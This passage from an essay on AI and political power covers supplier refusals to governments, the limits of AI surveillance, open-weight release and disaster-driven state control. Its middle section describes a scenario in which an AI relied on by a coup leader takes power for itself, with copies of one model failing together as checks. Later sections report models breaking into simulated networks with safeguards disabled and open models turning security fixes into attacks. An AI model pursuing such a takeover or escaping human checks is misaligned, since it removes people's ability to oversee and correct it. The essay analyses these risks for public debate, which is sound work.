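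The government's concern was reasonable, because an army that depends on a model is vulnerable if the supplier can alter the model or restrict its use. It is also not obvious that a company's unelected executives should decide what a democracy's army may do. But the two uses that Anthropic banned would help a government replace soldiers who might refuse to fire and analysts who might leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did.

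The refusal kept Claude out of those uses, but the Pentagon could still turn to another company or install an open-weight model. Competition between suppliers helps challengers get hold of AI, but it also means that one supplier's refusal achieves little. The police in Belgrade mattered because so many of them held back at once. Companies could have a similar effect only if nearly all the leading ones set the same limits, or if the law imposed them.

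What a company loses by refusing a government also depends on the country. Anthropic could take the US government to court and keep selling to other customers. Pavel Durov refused the Russian security service and lost his company.

AI companies may also become powerful themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats companies, and some AI systems, as centres of power alongside the state and the public. An executive who took over a government using AI that was secretly loyal to them would also be a challenger.

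### Why AI might leave autocrats less secure

Some researchers think AI will help dictators less than they expect. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold. If officials set it low, they punish many harmless people and cause a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents.

Catching more opponents means wrongly flagging more people, and this trade-off is severe because serious opponents are rare. In a city of 10 million people with 1,000 organisers, a system that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. With a stricter threshold, it might wrongly flag 0.1%, or about 10,000 people, but catch only 500 organisers.

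Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's abrupt easing of its strict Covid rules after the November 2022 protests. They add that officials have reasons to manipulate the figures they report, and people adapt by wearing masks or using coded language.

Better engineering can't remove the trade-off, but it can make it much smaller. In a population of about 10 million with 1,000 organisers, a system that caught 99% of the organisers and wrongly flagged 0.01% of other people would produce 990 correct names and about 1,000 wrong ones. Police could check a list that short by hand. The Covid example also fits imperfectly, because people were protesting against harsh rules that applied to nearly everyone, not against a program that had picked out the wrong suspects.

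The argument is stronger against the idea that AI makes a government all-knowing. Anastasopoulos and Lian, like Evgeny Morozov, think that governments gain from exaggerating how much they can see, and they urge democratic movements to challenge this "panopticon bluff".

Rulers could also lose control of the AI itself, according to Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025). Veitch argues that autonomous systems are moving beyond what law can restrain, because nobody can punish a program or deter it with a threat. In Veitch's view, governments lose power to these systems as they build them into their basic work, and authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. The argument is mostly legal and philosophical, and Veitch offers little evidence about how often governments lose control.

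A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seized power through AI would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. That would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. Rulers have always run a similar risk with generals and bodyguards, but they could set one general to watch another. Copies of a single model might be less useful as checks on each other, because they could all fail in the same way.

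If this is right, a cautious autocrat would keep more human soldiers and officials, who could still refuse orders. A reckless one might not see the danger in time. The autocrat would then fall, but no human challenger would benefit, and the public might be worse off than before.

### Would a disaster strengthen the state?

The best political argument for releasing model weights widely is that it stops a few people from having advanced AI to themselves. The best argument against it is that some users will want to hurt large numbers of people. If 50 million people had a model and one in 10 million wanted to kill at random, that would be five people. The harm they could do would depend on how much the model helped them and on the skills and materials they already had.

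AI's hacking skills are improving quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. Until April no model had completed a much easier test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do to a well-guarded company. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar skills could be available by about mid-2027.

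Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests, even before anyone alters them. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but a small charity or a rural hospital may take months to install the fixes.

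A disaster would probably lead the public to accept more state control, at least for a while. After revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II, his son widened the powers of the police. In September 2001, just after the attacks on New York and Washington, a Pew Research Center poll found that 55% of Americans thought people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later only 40% thought so, but some of the powers granted after the attacks were still in use. Congress had passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, and the NSA later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015.

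The kind of control would depend on how people got the AI. If a terrorist used a company's service, the government could impose stricter rules on a handful of companies. If the terrorist used a downloaded model, there would be no company to regulate, and officials would have a reason to track who owned powerful chips or to inspect what people ran on their own machines. Releasing a model to protect people from the state could therefore lead to much closer surveillance of them.

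Secrecy would still be risky, because it would leave the most capable AI with the people Davidson and colleagues worry about. There are options between secrecy and publishing everything. Davidson and colleagues, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, favour giving many separate parties access to the best systems. Courts, opposition parties and newspapers could use models as good as the government's through several competing companies, which would keep the safeguards on. Developers could publish the weights of less dangerous models and hold back others until defenders had time to repair the flaws those models can find. Challengers would still depend on companies for the best AI, so this access would protect them only where courts could stop a government from ordering the companies to cut them off.
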